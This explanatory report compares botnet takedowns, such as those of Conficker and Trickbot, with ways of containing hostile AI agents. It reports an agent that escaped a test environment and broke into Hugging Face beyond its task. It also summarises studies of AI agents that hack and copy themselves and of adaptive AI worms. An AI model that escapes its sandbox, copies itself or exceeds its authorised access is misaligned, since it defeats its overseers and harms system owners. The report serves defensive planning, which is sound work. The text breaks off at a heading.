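# Botnet and malware takedowns as precedents for containing hostile AI agents

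## What are botnets and takedowns, and why compare them with hostile AI agents?

A botnet is a network of computers, phones, cameras or other connected devices infected with malware that makes them carry out someone else's commands, usually without their owners' knowledge. Each infected device is a bot, and the person or group that runs and profits from the network is its operator. According to an analysis by Kepner, Bernays and colleagues from MIT, Akamai and other institutions, operators use botnets to send spam and phishing messages, scan the internet for more targets, run ransomware schemes, fake clicks on advertisements and flood websites with traffic until they fail. A single botnet can include millions of machines.

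A takedown is a coordinated action meant to stop a botnet or other criminal malware from working. Coalitions of companies, researchers, courts and police have carried out many takedowns since the Conficker worm appeared in 2008. This record now matters beyond cybercrime because in 2026 two research groups built AI agents that copy themselves from one machine to the next. Takedowns are the closest thing defenders have to a practised routine for disabling hostile software that already runs on thousands of other people's computers.

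### From first infection to taking orders

Sality, a botnet that authorities and private partners disrupted at the end of August 2026, shows how an infection unfolds. It began in 2003 as a virus that infected executable files (programs). When somebody copied an infected file to another computer and opened it, that computer became infected too. At this stage the malware can run on the computer, but it has to find the operator's instructions before it is useful to them.

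In most botnets, infected machines (bots) fetch their instructions from a control server, also called a command-and-control or C2 server. A new bot contacts the server and waits for instructions. Kepner and colleagues note that bots often "beacon", sending regular messages to possible control servers, and that anyone who watches enough network traffic can see this pattern. A fixed server is also a weak point for the operator, because if defenders seize it or the domain name that leads to it, the bots keep contacting an address that no longer gives them instructions.

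Operators have found ways around this, such as the domain generation algorithm, which Conficker made famous. This code inside the malware computes a new list of internet addresses each day, typically from the date. The operator runs the same code, registers one of the names in advance and places the day's orders there, while the infected machines try names from the list until one responds. Seizing yesterday's address then achieves nothing, and defenders have to block or register every name on the list, while the operator needs only one that works. But the code is on every infected machine, so analysts who take it apart can compute tomorrow's list as easily as the operator can. The bots' many failed lookups also help defenders detect them. Kepner and colleagues include failed domain requests and randomised names among the behaviours that network monitoring can flag.

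A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server, so its machines pass orders to one another. Sality switched to this design, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. Each infected machine kept a list of "super peers", publicly reachable machines that relayed information between bots. The bots received further malware through this network and from a set of web domains. For roughly the last eight years, that malware was mostly EggJagger, a program that watches the clipboard for a cryptocurrency wallet address and can replace it with the attacker's own. The computer's owner might notice nothing until a payment went to the wrong wallet. CrowdStrike, the security company that led the technical work against Sality, estimated that the operator stole at least $150,000 this way.

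A person still controls a peer-to-peer botnet, although its design hides the operator and removes the obvious target for a takedown. In *Botnet Takedown Initiatives*, Shirazi (2015) cites earlier research for the point that bots follow a controller's instructions whatever kind of network carries them.

Defenders usually respond to both designs with a sinkhole, a server they control. They redirect infected machines to it so that they can count them and stop them from receiving the criminals' orders. If a botnet relies on a central server, defenders may only need to take over its domain name and point it somewhere harmless. For Sality, CrowdStrike had to inject false entries into the super-peer lists, after which more than 15,000 infected computers lost contact with the rest of the botnet and its operator.

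Many operators run malware services, renting their malware or infected machines to other criminals who commit the final crime. *Botnet business models, takedown attempts, and the darkweb market*, a survey from Aalborg University, describes a trade in which customers rent or buy all or part of a botnet, or hire a service such as a denial-of-service attack. A botnet can therefore matter mainly because it gives other criminals access to victims' computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, Qakbot infected more than 700,000 computers and facilitated ransomware deployments. Successful action against such a service interrupts its customers' business as well as the operator's.

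### What a takedown is for

Shirazi defines takedowns as the actions that lead to identifying and disrupting a botnet's control infrastructure. In practice the work is broader, and Kepner and colleagues describe a process that takes months to years. Investigators identify the botnet's targets, find infected machines, study the malware to learn how it spreads and communicates, repair those machines, and seize the domain names that the operator uses for control. This work has four separate aims, and an operation can achieve one while missing the rest.

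Cutting off control stops new orders from reaching the bots but leaves the malware on the infected machines. Cleanup, which means removing that malware, is slower because the machines belong to thousands of people, most of whom do not know about the infection. After the Sality operation, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that took part, began working with internet providers and national response teams to trace infected systems and warn their owners. One of its directors, David Watson, pointed out that compromised machines could still give attackers a foothold inside organisations. Police sometimes shorten this process by deleting the malware remotely. Wilde and Landi (2024), in *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, call this "hack-to-patch" and note that it often happens without the owner's prior knowledge.

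Police would most like to catch the operators, but they seldom do. Wilde and Landi, who interviewed dozens of officials, lawyers and security practitioners, explain that operators tend to live in countries that will not extradite them, and that even requests under a legal assistance treaty can take months or years. No one was arrested in the Sality case. CrowdStrike believes the group works from the Bashkortostan region of Russia, but the authorities have not publicly identified anyone.

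That leaves making the criminals' work harder. A takedown forces operators to rebuild, may damage their reputation with customers, and can sow distrust within a group. Wilde and Landi borrow an argument from the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who says that nobody concludes from the occasional bank robbery that laws against theft are useless. The law often tolerates some evasion because perfect control would cost too much. By that standard, a takedown can be worthwhile even if the botnet comes back. The argument holds only if the damage from the remaining crime stays limited.

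### Speed, completeness and durability

There is no standard measure of whether takedowns work. Wilde and Landi list several candidates, including hours of lost work, money lost and the number of victims spared, and find no agreement on any of them. Shirazi assembled a preliminary database of 19 takedowns and proposed dimensions for comparing them. Operations can be compared using three measures that partly overlap with Shirazi's.

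Speed here means the time from the discovery of the malware to the action against it. Discovery is the starting point because defenders could not have acted sooner, but malware may spread for a long time before anyone notices it. Kepner and colleagues say detection often comes months after an attacker begins preparing, so this measure understates how long the malware operated unopposed.

Completeness is the share of the botnet that the operation removed. If $N$ machines were infected beforehand and $R$ remain infected afterwards, the completeness of cleanup is $1 - R/N$. The same formula can describe control, where $N$ is the number of machines that could receive the operator's orders and $R$ is the number that still can. The two results can differ widely. On the day of the Sality operation, completeness was high for control and close to zero for cleanup, so a claim that defenders "took down"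 some percentage of a botnet means little unless we know which machines they counted. $N$ is also uncertain. Shirazi notes that studies define a botnet's size differently because of cloned bots, temporary migration and hidden structure.

Durability is the time until regrouping, the return of the same malware or the same operators, and it varies widely. Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013) reports that a very similar network replaced the Kelihos.B botnet less than a day after a coalition of companies sinkholed it. Security firms then argued over whether the old botnet had really gone, so even the date of a return can be a matter of judgement. Emotet returned almost a year after police disrupted it. European participants told Wilde and Landi that they had expected it back within months, and one said of the longer absence, "we considered that success".

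Shirazi's model also includes collateral damage, the number of organisations that the takedown itself harms. It limits the other three, since defenders could act faster and more completely if they did not have to avoid harming other organisations.

For malware that copies itself, the doubling time also matters. This is how long the infected population takes to double. The shorter it is, the more harm a delay does and the sooner a few surviving copies become many.

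### What an AI agent is made of

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions on computers over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, describes a cycle in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools it has, observes the result, and repeats. Without this cycle, the program would only answer questions. Software called the harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it. Additional software, called the scaffold, can add tools or a memory.

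The model itself is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. With a closed model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, which it can withdraw.

Copying an agent means moving the weights, the software that runs them, the harness and the instructions onto a machine powerful enough to use them. This takes much more computing power than Sality, which needed only an ordinary PC. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a Palisade Research study, Air, Volkov and colleagues used one open-weight model whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes. It needs two high-end graphics processors (GPUs), which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Smaller models in the study ran on a single GPU at $1 to $2 an hour.

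AI can be involved in an attack in three ways, which the phrase "AI malware" tends to run together.

A criminal may use AI as a tool. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) cites Google's reporting on attackers who use AI for adaptive malware and for writing malicious scripts. The attacks may be faster or more varied, but a person still chooses the targets and collects the money, and it may still be possible to seize the usual infrastructure.

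A person may instead release an AI worm, which is self-copying malware that uses an AI model to choose how to enter each new machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one in an isolated test network. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, and patching the flaws they exploit stops it. The AI worm examines each target and devises an attack for it. It runs an open-weight model on GPUs in the machines it has captured, so no AI company can cut it off by closing an account. Captured machines that lack the hardware send their queries to those that have it. The person who released such a worm may or may not keep a way to control it.

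Finally, an agent may copy itself or break into systems although nobody told it to. Air and colleagues treat this as a separate threat from the deliberately released worm. Such an agent needs the propensity to replicate as well as the capability, and their experiments measured only capability. They add that a rogue frontier model would also have to smuggle out or recreate its own weights and then find hardware that can run them.

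It is not always clear whether an AI agent is following instructions or acting on its own initiative. In 2026, an agent powered by OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Researchers had set the agent a cybersecurity benchmark but had not told it to break in. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that it pursued its objective far beyond what they intended.

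A hostile autonomous agent is one that pursues harmful ends without a person directing each step. The term covers AI worms and agents acting on their own initiative, but not criminals who use AI as a tool.

### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

Botnets and self-copying agents pose a similar practical problem. Both are spread over many machines whose owners never agreed to take part, so defenders cannot simply switch them off. Both also cross national borders. Shirazi lists differences in time zone, language and law among the reasons botnets are hard to dismantle, and the operation against Qakbot involved actions in seven countries. Agents would not be the first hostile software without a central server. Guan and colleagues stress that their worm has no single point of control whose removal would halt it, and Sality also had no central server.

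Botnets and hostile AI agents differ in how they adapt. To adapt a botnet to defenders, a human operator has to notice the problem, write a new version and send it out, which takes time and a working channel to the bots. The worm that Guan and colleagues built could revise its approach on the spot when an attack failed, and in their tests it exploited flaws that had become public only after its model's training ended. Defences that depend on knowing the malware's code in advance, such as predicting the list of domains it will use, are less effective when the attack is new each time.

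Hostile AI agents may also differ from botnets in whether a human operates them. Cutting off control works on a botnet because the bots wait for orders. Arrests and efforts to make the business unprofitable require somebody to arrest or discourage. A person launches an AI worm, but its copies might carry on without that person. An agent acting on its own initiative may have no operator.

The difference in hardware needs favours defenders, at least for now. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. They think the main bottleneck for an agent trying to replicate outside the laboratory is probably finding such servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. They expect this constraint to loosen as capable models get smaller and more suitable GPUs come into use.

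## What did the Conficker coalition achieve, and what did it fail to finish?

Conficker spread through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released an emergency patch on 23 October 2008, about four weeks before the worm appeared. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the U.S. Department of Homeland Security, quotes measurements from SRI International, a research institute in California. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour tried to break into SRI's monitoring network, little more than usual. By nine the next morning, the number had reached 115,000 an hour. One security firm estimated in January 2009 that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

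An infected machine scanned the internet for new victims without instructions, and needed its domain generation algorithm only to receive new software. Version A of the worm generated 250 domain names a day under five top-level domains, which are endings such as .com and .org. Each ending has a registry, the organisation that records who owns which name. Version B appeared on 29 December and used a separate list of 250 names under eight endings. It also spread through USB sticks and by guessing weak passwords, reaching computers that version A could not.

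### Registering the names first

To predict the domain names, researchers had to work out how the worm made them. *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) describes the steps. The worm got the date from a well-known website, such as Google or Baidu. It turned the date into a seed, a starting number for a routine whose output looks random but is always the same for the same seed. The routine picked a length of 5 to 11 letters, then each letter, then an ending, and repeated this until it had 250 names.

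Researchers worked out which domain names Conficker would use on future days by rebuilding its name generator and running their own copy. The simplest method, setting an infected test machine's clock forward, was not enough by itself because the worm took the date from websites. Cisco Talos' *Making Conficker cough up goods* describes how one analyst found the generator by looking for the two places where the worm read the system time, and saw that this code would run on its own. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, later computed a whole year of names.

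Defenders who owned a domain name could sinkhole the bots that contacted it, but they could not send those bots a program that removed the worm, because they lacked the private key $d$ needed to sign it. Porras and colleagues explain that Conficker's creators computed a short fingerprint $M$ of each program they wanted to send, encrypted the program using $M$ as the key, and signed $M$ with $d$, giving $S = M^d \bmod N$. Each bot carried the matching public values $e$ and $N$. It recovered $M = S^e \bmod N$, decrypted the program, and discarded it unless its fingerprint matched $M$.

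SRI and Kaspersky had a list of domain names about a week before Christmas, according to *How security experts defended against Conficker*, and Rick Wesson of the security company Support Intelligence acted on it within days. Piscitello (2010) writes in *Conficker Summary and Review* that the company was soon registering 500 names a day at its own expense. Bowden, in *The last word*, puts the price at about $10 a name, which would come to about $5,000 a day.

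In late 2008, the security firm FireEye registered the domain names that a spam botnet called Srizbi would use next. This kept the botnet's operators out for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford to register more names and the operators regained control.

On 28 January 2009 Support Intelligence asked ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, for help with the fees. The same day the Shadowserver Foundation set up a mailing list for people working on the worm. Most of those who would lead the effort met in Atlanta on 3 February. The three companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz agreed to block Conficker's names themselves, and ICANN waived its fees, which it had never been asked to do before. Soon afterwards, China's registry agreed to block the names under .cn.

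Microsoft announced the Conficker Working Group on 12 February, twelve weeks after the worm appeared, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's creators. By that day the group had registered every domain name for the next ten days, according to a Microsoft account reprinted in CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response*. The names led to six sinkholes. The group pooled the sinkhole records at Georgia Tech, which the competing security companies accepted as neutral ground.

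### Fifty thousand names a day

Conficker's authors were following these efforts. Four days after the announcement, a modified version B appeared that could receive updates without contacting a domain. By early March, researchers had identified version C, which was largely a rewrite. From 1 April it would compute 50,000 domain names a day under about 110 top-level domains, most of them national ones. It also let infected machines pass updates to one another, as Sality's peer-to-peer network did.

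The longer list also made it harder for Conficker's authors to reach infected machines. Machines running version A or B tried every name on their list, so one registered name could reach all of them. Each machine running version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If each machine chose at random, registering $k$ names would let the authors reach roughly $1 - 0.99^k$ of the machines in a day, which is 1% with one name and about half with 70. Defenders had far more names to block, but missing one would now expose far fewer machines, at least until those machines passed the update on to others.

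ICANN had less than three weeks to prepare. Its staff had to find someone with authority at each of more than 100 registries, and some of the contact details they held were wrong. They sent each registry its own list of domain names, which the registry had to withhold from sale without compensation.

Somebody had to check each domain name that already had an owner. Infected machines were going to contact a name owned by Southwest Airlines on 13 March, so the airline redirected that name to a sinkhole to keep the traffic from swamping its website. The group occasionally shut down a legitimate site by mistake and restored it when the owner complained.

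Some national registries would not act without a court order. Piscitello, who worked on ICANN's security staff, notes that even one day's delay weakens the response when the list of domain names to block changes daily. Microsoft reports that the registries for all 110 top-level domains cooperated, but Piscitello and the Rendon Group both describe some that refused. Their evidence is better because ICANN made the requests and the Rendon Group interviewed registry staff. Piscitello concludes that blocking names at the registries does not scale. Conficker's creators could lengthen the list by changing their code, and each top-level domain they added meant that another organisation had to agree, act on time and avoid mistakes.

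### What got through in spring 2009

The coalition had already made mistakes with the shorter lists, which required it to block 500 domain names a day, or about 15,000 a month. It missed two, on 10 and 17 March, mostly through human error (another passage of the Rendon Group's study says three). Conficker's creators used the gaps to move machines from version B to version C. In all, nearly a million machines made the switch.

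On 1 April, after weeks of alarmed press coverage, nothing visible happened. Hypponen (2009), of the security firm F-Secure, had told the public to expect this, because most infected machines ran version B, which the date did not affect. The Rendon Group reports that the coalition had blocked all the worm's domain names. Bowden writes that the worm found one or two unblocked names that day and used them to send spam for fake security software, but he is probably confusing this with what happened a week later by another route.

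On 7 or 8 April, version E reached the machines running version C through their peer-to-peer channel, which no registry could block. It installed a spam program called Waledac and fake antivirus software that frightened people into paying. Version E deleted itself on 3 May. The Rendon Group suspects that Conficker's creators had rented out the network.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake antivirus, at $50 to $100 each, and that in 2011 police arrested several people linked to the $72 million scheme. There were only about that many version C machines, so the scheme probably also found victims in other ways. Even so, somebody used the part of the network that had escaped the blocking to commit fraud.

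### How the participants judged their work

For its study, the Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group, asked each the same seven questions, and let them correct the draft. The members were judging their own work, so their praise is weak evidence and their admissions of failure deserve more weight.

All but one called the group a success, or a qualified success, at slowing the worm and keeping its authors from using the network for a major attack. That judgement is sound for versions A and B, which made up most of the network, but less so for version C. In December 2009, machines running A or B were contacting the sinkholes from about six million internet addresses, and the worm's authors had not reached those machines since the slips in March.

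Cleanup went badly. Members called it an "absolute failure" and said it was "barely even touched". In February, some thought they only needed to hold off Conficker's authors until patches and antivirus tools finished the cleanup, and the coalition did not form a cleanup subgroup until after April. Contact with internet providers depended on members' personal connections. One member pointed out that a company can earn money by cleaning up a particular provider's network, but nobody pays for cleaning up the internet as a whole.

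The group also never learned who wrote the worm. Members counted this as a failure of the wider effort, though they thought identifying criminals was a job for the police. They got little help from the U.S. government, and one member described its role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

The blocking also had to continue for as long as infected machines existed, and it relied on volunteers, many of whom had other full-time jobs. Some national registries stopped blocking version C's names. When the interviewer asked members what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, the most common answer was to prepare for a longer effort. Several members thought a handful of paid staff could have done the daily checking. When asked whether defenders could have handled two such worms at once, one member said they had already tried and lost. The member said that Zeus, a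 botnet that stole from bank accounts, "got so big" because everyone was busy with Conficker.

### Six years of cleanup

The coalition's sinkholes kept recording the machines that contacted them, and Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology obtained the logs from February 2009 to September 2014. In most botnets, the number of infected machines depends on both the operators' and the defenders' actions. Conficker's creators had abandoned it, so a fall in its numbers mainly reflected cleanup, including the replacement of old computers.

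The logs list internet addresses, and one machine can appear under many. German providers typically gave a customer a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months, so a weekly count of addresses would have made Germany look much worse than it was. The researchers counted the addresses that appeared in an average hour, which misses many machines but makes comparisons between countries fairer.

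They divided the result by each country's number of broadband subscribers. They also threw out the 10% of weekly values that lay furthest from the median of the surrounding two months, since most sudden drops came from sinkholes that had stopped working. India and Malaysia had measurement problems too severe to correct, and the researchers left them out. That gave them 62 countries, and to each they fitted a curve with two parts:

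$$
\text{bots}(t) =
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}} & \text{if } t < t_P \\[2ex]
H\,e^{-\gamma (t-t_P)} & \text{if } t \ge t_P
\end{cases}
$$

Before the peak at time $t_P$, infections grow toward a ceiling $K$, quickly at first and then more slowly, with growth rate $r$ and midpoint $t_0$. After the peak, they fall from its height $H$ by a constant percentage each week, set by the decay rate $\gamma$. The researchers had tried standard epidemic models, but these fitted less well, and for some countries very different values of their parameters fitted the data equally well. The simpler curve matched the data for every country closely, with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 1.

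Infections peaked around the end of 2010, about twenty months after the last known act by Conficker's creators. Asghari and colleagues think the worm had by then run out of vulnerable machines. Until that point, a typical country had more infected machines than when the coalition began its work, so the measure of cleanup completeness was negative. This period is the closest precedent in the takedown record for an AI worm that keeps copying itself after the person who released it has gone.

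Infections then declined slowly. The median decay rate was 0.009 a week, so the median country lost $1 - e^{-0.009 \times 52}$, or 37%, of its infected machines in a year. At that rate, halving the number takes about 77 weeks and removing 99% takes almost ten years. The slowest countries lost about 23% a year and the fastest more than half. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so the owners of infected machines were replacing or upgrading them later than other owners did.

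Governments and industry groups in Germany, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Ireland and the Netherlands had set up national centres to speed up the cleanup. A typical centre collected data on infected machines, told internet providers which customers had them, and offered those customers removal tools or a telephone helpline. Finland had run a similar scheme since 2005. Asghari and colleagues compared how quickly infections declined in countries with and without such centres and found no visible difference ($p = 0.54$).

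In nearly every one of these countries, most infected machines belonged to customers of ordinary internet providers, so infections in company and university networks, which the centres did not cover, are unlikely to explain the centres' poor results. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data on, so the centres there do not appear to have ignored it. The providers may have done nothing with the data because they judged a botnet without an operator to be harmless.

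Because so few of the 62 countries had centres, the test could easily miss a modest benefit. Much of Germany's response to Conficker also came before its centre opened in 2010. Still, the comparison rules out a dramatic improvement. Two North American providers that notified customers on their own initiative told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

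Differences between countries had more to do with how people ran their computers. Among users of vulnerable Windows versions, infections peaked 5.5 times as high in countries where unlicensed software was common as in countries where it was rare, other things being equal. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the copy. Piracy and a general index of national IT development together explained 78% of the variation in peak height. The researchers infer that automatic updates and automatic removal tools, which don't need the owner to notice a warning or act on it, are among the strongest means of cleanup.

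Providers who left the remaining machines infected were probably wrong to do so, because those machines were open to other malware. Asghari and colleagues compared sinkhole records for Conficker and GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, over six weeks in late 2014. About 15% of the IP addresses in the GameOver Zeus records also appeared in the Conficker records. Shared and changing addresses could inflate that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6%.

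The last infections have been especially slow to disappear. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* reports more than 700,000 infected addresses still contacting the worm's domains nearly seven years after the outbreak. Bekker (2019), in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*, gives an estimate of up to 500,000 machines. If the "nearly a million" that the Delft researchers counted had shrunk by 37% every year, only about 100,000 would have remained by then. These counts come from different methods, which may explain part of the gap.

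### Did the authors simply give up?

The coalition may owe some of its success to the worm's creators, who chose to stop. Bekker summarises a 2019 New York Times article by Mark Bowden, which draws on a 2015 paper from a restricted U.S. government journal and attributes the worm to Ukrainian criminals who wanted a platform for large-scale theft. According to the article, the worm grew far beyond what they had expected and alarmed security experts everywhere, until it was "too hot to use". Some members of the Working Group had suspected as much in 2009. The Rendon Group remarks that the worm's author did not seem to have tried his or her hardest.

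Conficker's authors did resist for a while, though. They responded to the coalition's announcement within four days, rewrote the worm within weeks, and exploited the domain names that the group missed in March. The attention that may have scared them off also came partly from the coalition, which had announced itself publicly and offered a reward for their capture. Criminals do not always abandon a botnet that defenders have taken over, since Srizbi's operators had returned as soon as FireEye stopped paying for domain names.

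Blocking is a good explanation for the silence after March 2009 on machines running versions A and B, because Conficker's authors had no other way to reach most of them. But it is not a complete explanation, since members of the coalition admitted to the Rendon Group that their method had to be nearly perfect and that a truly determined author would have found another mistake.

Blocking domains cannot explain why version C went quiet, because its creators could have used its peer-to-peer channel again at any time. The channel had worked in April 2009, and the coalition had no means of closing it. In December, eight months after the last update, machines running version C were still active at between 300,000 and 400,000 internet addresses.

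## How do companies use civil courts to seize a botnet's servers?

Some national registries that ICANN approached about Conficker would not block domain names without a court order. In February 2010, Microsoft obtained a court order against a different botnet, Waledac, by suing its unidentified operators in a U.S. federal court. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists this as the first takedown by the company's Digital Crimes Unit through a civil lawsuit. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) reports a total of around 40 cases since 2008.

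A company such as Microsoft can sue a botnet's operator in civil court. The judge cannot send anyone to prison, but can order other companies to hand over the botnet's domain names and disconnect its servers, so Microsoft doesn't have to catch the operator or even learn the operator's name. This works only if a company within the court's jurisdiction controls something the botnet depends on.

### How a case proceeds

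A case Microsoft brought in June 2026 shows the steps and how long they take. It targeted Amadey, which installs other malware on computers it infects, and StealC, which steals passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Separate developers sell the two programs as malware services.

Investigators first list the domains and servers that control the malware. Bitsight's *Amadey and StealC* describes how the security company helped do this for two malware programs. Its researchers collected samples of both, extracted the server addresses hidden in them, and wrote software that posed as a newly infected computer to check whether each server was working and what it would send. They also registered control domains that the criminals had left unclaimed. Over 90 days, Amadey infections at about 200,000 internet addresses contacted Bitsight's sinkhole, a server set up to receive the malware's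 traffic.

On 10 June, Microsoft filed a sealed complaint in a federal court in Miami against five "John Does", the American legal term for unidentified defendants. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), the public notice of the case, lists the company's other filings that day, including requests to keep the case secret, serve the defendants electronically, and gather evidence from others sooner than court rules normally allow. The next day, the court granted these requests and issued a temporary restraining order, which holds until the judge can hear both sides.

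Federal rules let a judge issue a restraining order against a botnet's operators without notifying them if the company suing shows that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. An operator with a day's warning could set up new servers, send the bots an update that directs them there, and wipe the old machines. The order would then cover addresses that nobody used any more. The companies that carry out the order also have to act at nearly the same time, because one surviving server may be enough to send that update.

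Once a registry transfers a domain name, Microsoft can point it to a sinkhole, a server that records the addresses of the infected computers that contact it. Microsoft passes these addresses to internet providers and national response teams so that they can warn the computers' owners. If the malware contacts a server by its numerical IP address, there is no domain name to redirect, so the hosting company has to disconnect the server or hand it over.

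Microsoft published the case on 24 June. This served as formal notice to the defendants, who had 21 days to respond or risk losing by default. A restraining order issued without notice normally expires after 14 days unless the court extends it. The Miami court issued a modified order on 25 June, 14 days after the first, and a longer-lasting preliminary injunction on 7 July.

Operators often set up new servers after a seizure, and Microsoft would fall behind if it had to bring a new case each time. Some courts have therefore appointed a monitor to oversee the seizure of further domains as they appear. A monitor served until March 2025 in the case Microsoft brought against a Russian state hacking group in August 2016.

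### What Microsoft has to claim

Microsoft has to show that the malware harms the company as well as the people whose computers it infects. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main U.S. law against computer misuse, lets anyone sue who has suffered enough loss from unauthorised access. Trademark law applies when malware uses the Windows or Microsoft name to disguise itself, because users may blame the company for what the malware does. Microsoft's early botnet suits, including the one against Waledac, also claimed trespass to chattels, an old common-law claim for interfering with someone's movable property. American courts have applied this claim to computers, and it fits a flood of spam through Microsoft's email servers fairly well.

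Microsoft has since added other claims. In 2020, it argued that Trickbot infringed its copyright by using Microsoft's software code (SiliconANGLE, 2020). It pursued Amadey and StealC under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law against organised crime that also permits private lawsuits. RICO let Microsoft treat the two separately developed tools as parts of one conspiracy and pursue both in a single case.

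A US court order binds companies in the United States. This gives it wide reach, because the registry for .com is based in Virginia, where Microsoft filed its cases against Waledac and Trickbot. For servers abroad, Microsoft has usually needed help from local authorities or willing hosting companies. It brought its first major civil case outside the United States only in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft obtains UK and US court orders to disable cybercrime infrastructure*. That case, in Britain, concerned RedVDS, which rented virtual computers to fraudsters.

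Microsoft has also combined lawsuits with the Conficker coalition's method of blocking domain names in advance. In March 2020, it worked out the Necurs botnet's domain generation algorithm and blocked more than six million names that the bots would have tried in future. Conficker's version C generated that many in four months. With paid staff, court orders and partners in 35 countries, Microsoft could take the method considerably further than the Conficker volunteers had, although Piscitello had concluded from their work that blocking names at the registries did not scale.

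### Waledac, Rustock and Citadel

Waledac, the spam program that Conficker's version E installed in April 2009, had infected hundreds of thousands of computers. A court order in February 2010 cut off 277 Waledac domains, but the program also had a peer-to-peer channel, which Microsoft and its partners had to block by technical means.

In March 2011, Microsoft had to seize the physical servers that controlled Rustock, another spam botnet, because the bots contacted them by numerical address. Microsoft obtained court orders, and U.S. marshals accompanied its staff to several hosting facilities. Seizing the machines also preserved evidence, which Microsoft later passed to criminal investigators.

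Rustock's takedown is easier to assess than most because outsiders can measure spam daily. According to Microsoft, the botnet sent more than 30 billion messages a day at its peak, and up to 30–40% of the world's spam. Symantec, which filtered email for businesses, found that global spam fell by about a third within days of the raids. That roughly matches Rustock's share, so other spammers did not immediately fill the gap.

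The gains from takedowns often fade. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier research in which Edwards and colleagues modelled how takedowns affected the amount of spam leaving each internet provider. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks. Those that included a seizure, as Rustock's did, appeared to work best in the long run.

The Citadel malware stole online banking passwords, and many separate criminals used it to build their own botnets. In June 2013, Microsoft used one civil case to seize control servers and domains that supported about 1,400 of these botnets. Microsoft estimates that Citadel had infected about five million computers and links the malware to more than $500 million in thefts. The case showed that one lawsuit could reach hundreds of operators at once, but it angered researchers who were already sinkholing some of Citadel's domains.

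### How Trickbot's operators replaced their servers

Trickbot began as malware for stealing from bank accounts and became a major distributor of ransomware. Bajak reported in *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (2020) that Trickbot used more than a million computers when Microsoft announced its action against the botnet on 12 October 2020. The U.S. presidential election was three weeks away, and Microsoft mainly wanted to keep the operators from launching ransomware attacks before the election was over.

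A federal court in Virginia issued an order that let Microsoft disable the control servers' IP addresses and make the servers' contents inaccessible. The order also required hosting companies to suspend service to the operators and blocked the operators from buying or leasing more servers.

Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that by 18 October the company had disabled 120 of 128 Trickbot servers, or 94%. These included 62 of the 69 core servers it had identified and 58 of the 59 new servers the operators tried to add. The other seven core servers were internet-connected devices, such as home routers, that the operators had infected and used as servers.

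Microsoft went back to court for further orders as replacement servers appeared. It reports finding new servers, identifying the hosting company, choosing the legal route and disabling the servers in less than three hours. One hosting company acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft.

This speed mattered because the number of replacement servers working at any moment is roughly the number added per day multiplied by the days each one survives. The operators added 59 servers in six days, or about 10 a day. If each lasted three hours, about one would be working at a time, which is what Microsoft found on 18 October. If each had lasted a full day, about ten would have been working. Operators, or an AI agent, adding servers ten times as fast could have kept about 12 running even if each lasted only three hours.

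The 94% figure covers only the servers that Microsoft had found. Disabling them may have cut off a smaller share of the bots, because a bot may need only one working server to receive orders. Microsoft also warned that snapshots from a single moment could mislead.

Other observers were doubtful at first. Krebs on Security reported on the day of the announcement that the operation did not seem to have disabled Trickbot completely. CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* reports that several security companies saw little sign of a major impact, although one saw more encouraging signs by 20 October. That week, Intel 471, a company that tracks cybercriminals, found that newly observed control servers could not respond to bots, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft Says Most TrickBot Servers Are Down* (2020). This is better evidence than the server count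 because it bears directly on whether the botnet still worked.

The operators also turned to a rival gang to deliver malware they had previously distributed through Trickbot. Microsoft took this as a sign of desperation, and it probably was, but it also let the operators continue while their own servers were down. U.S. Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, was attacking Trickbot at the same time, so it may have caused some of the disruption.

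Trickbot survived the takedown. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) lists it among the malware that police from seven countries acted against in May 2025.

### How soon Lumma came back

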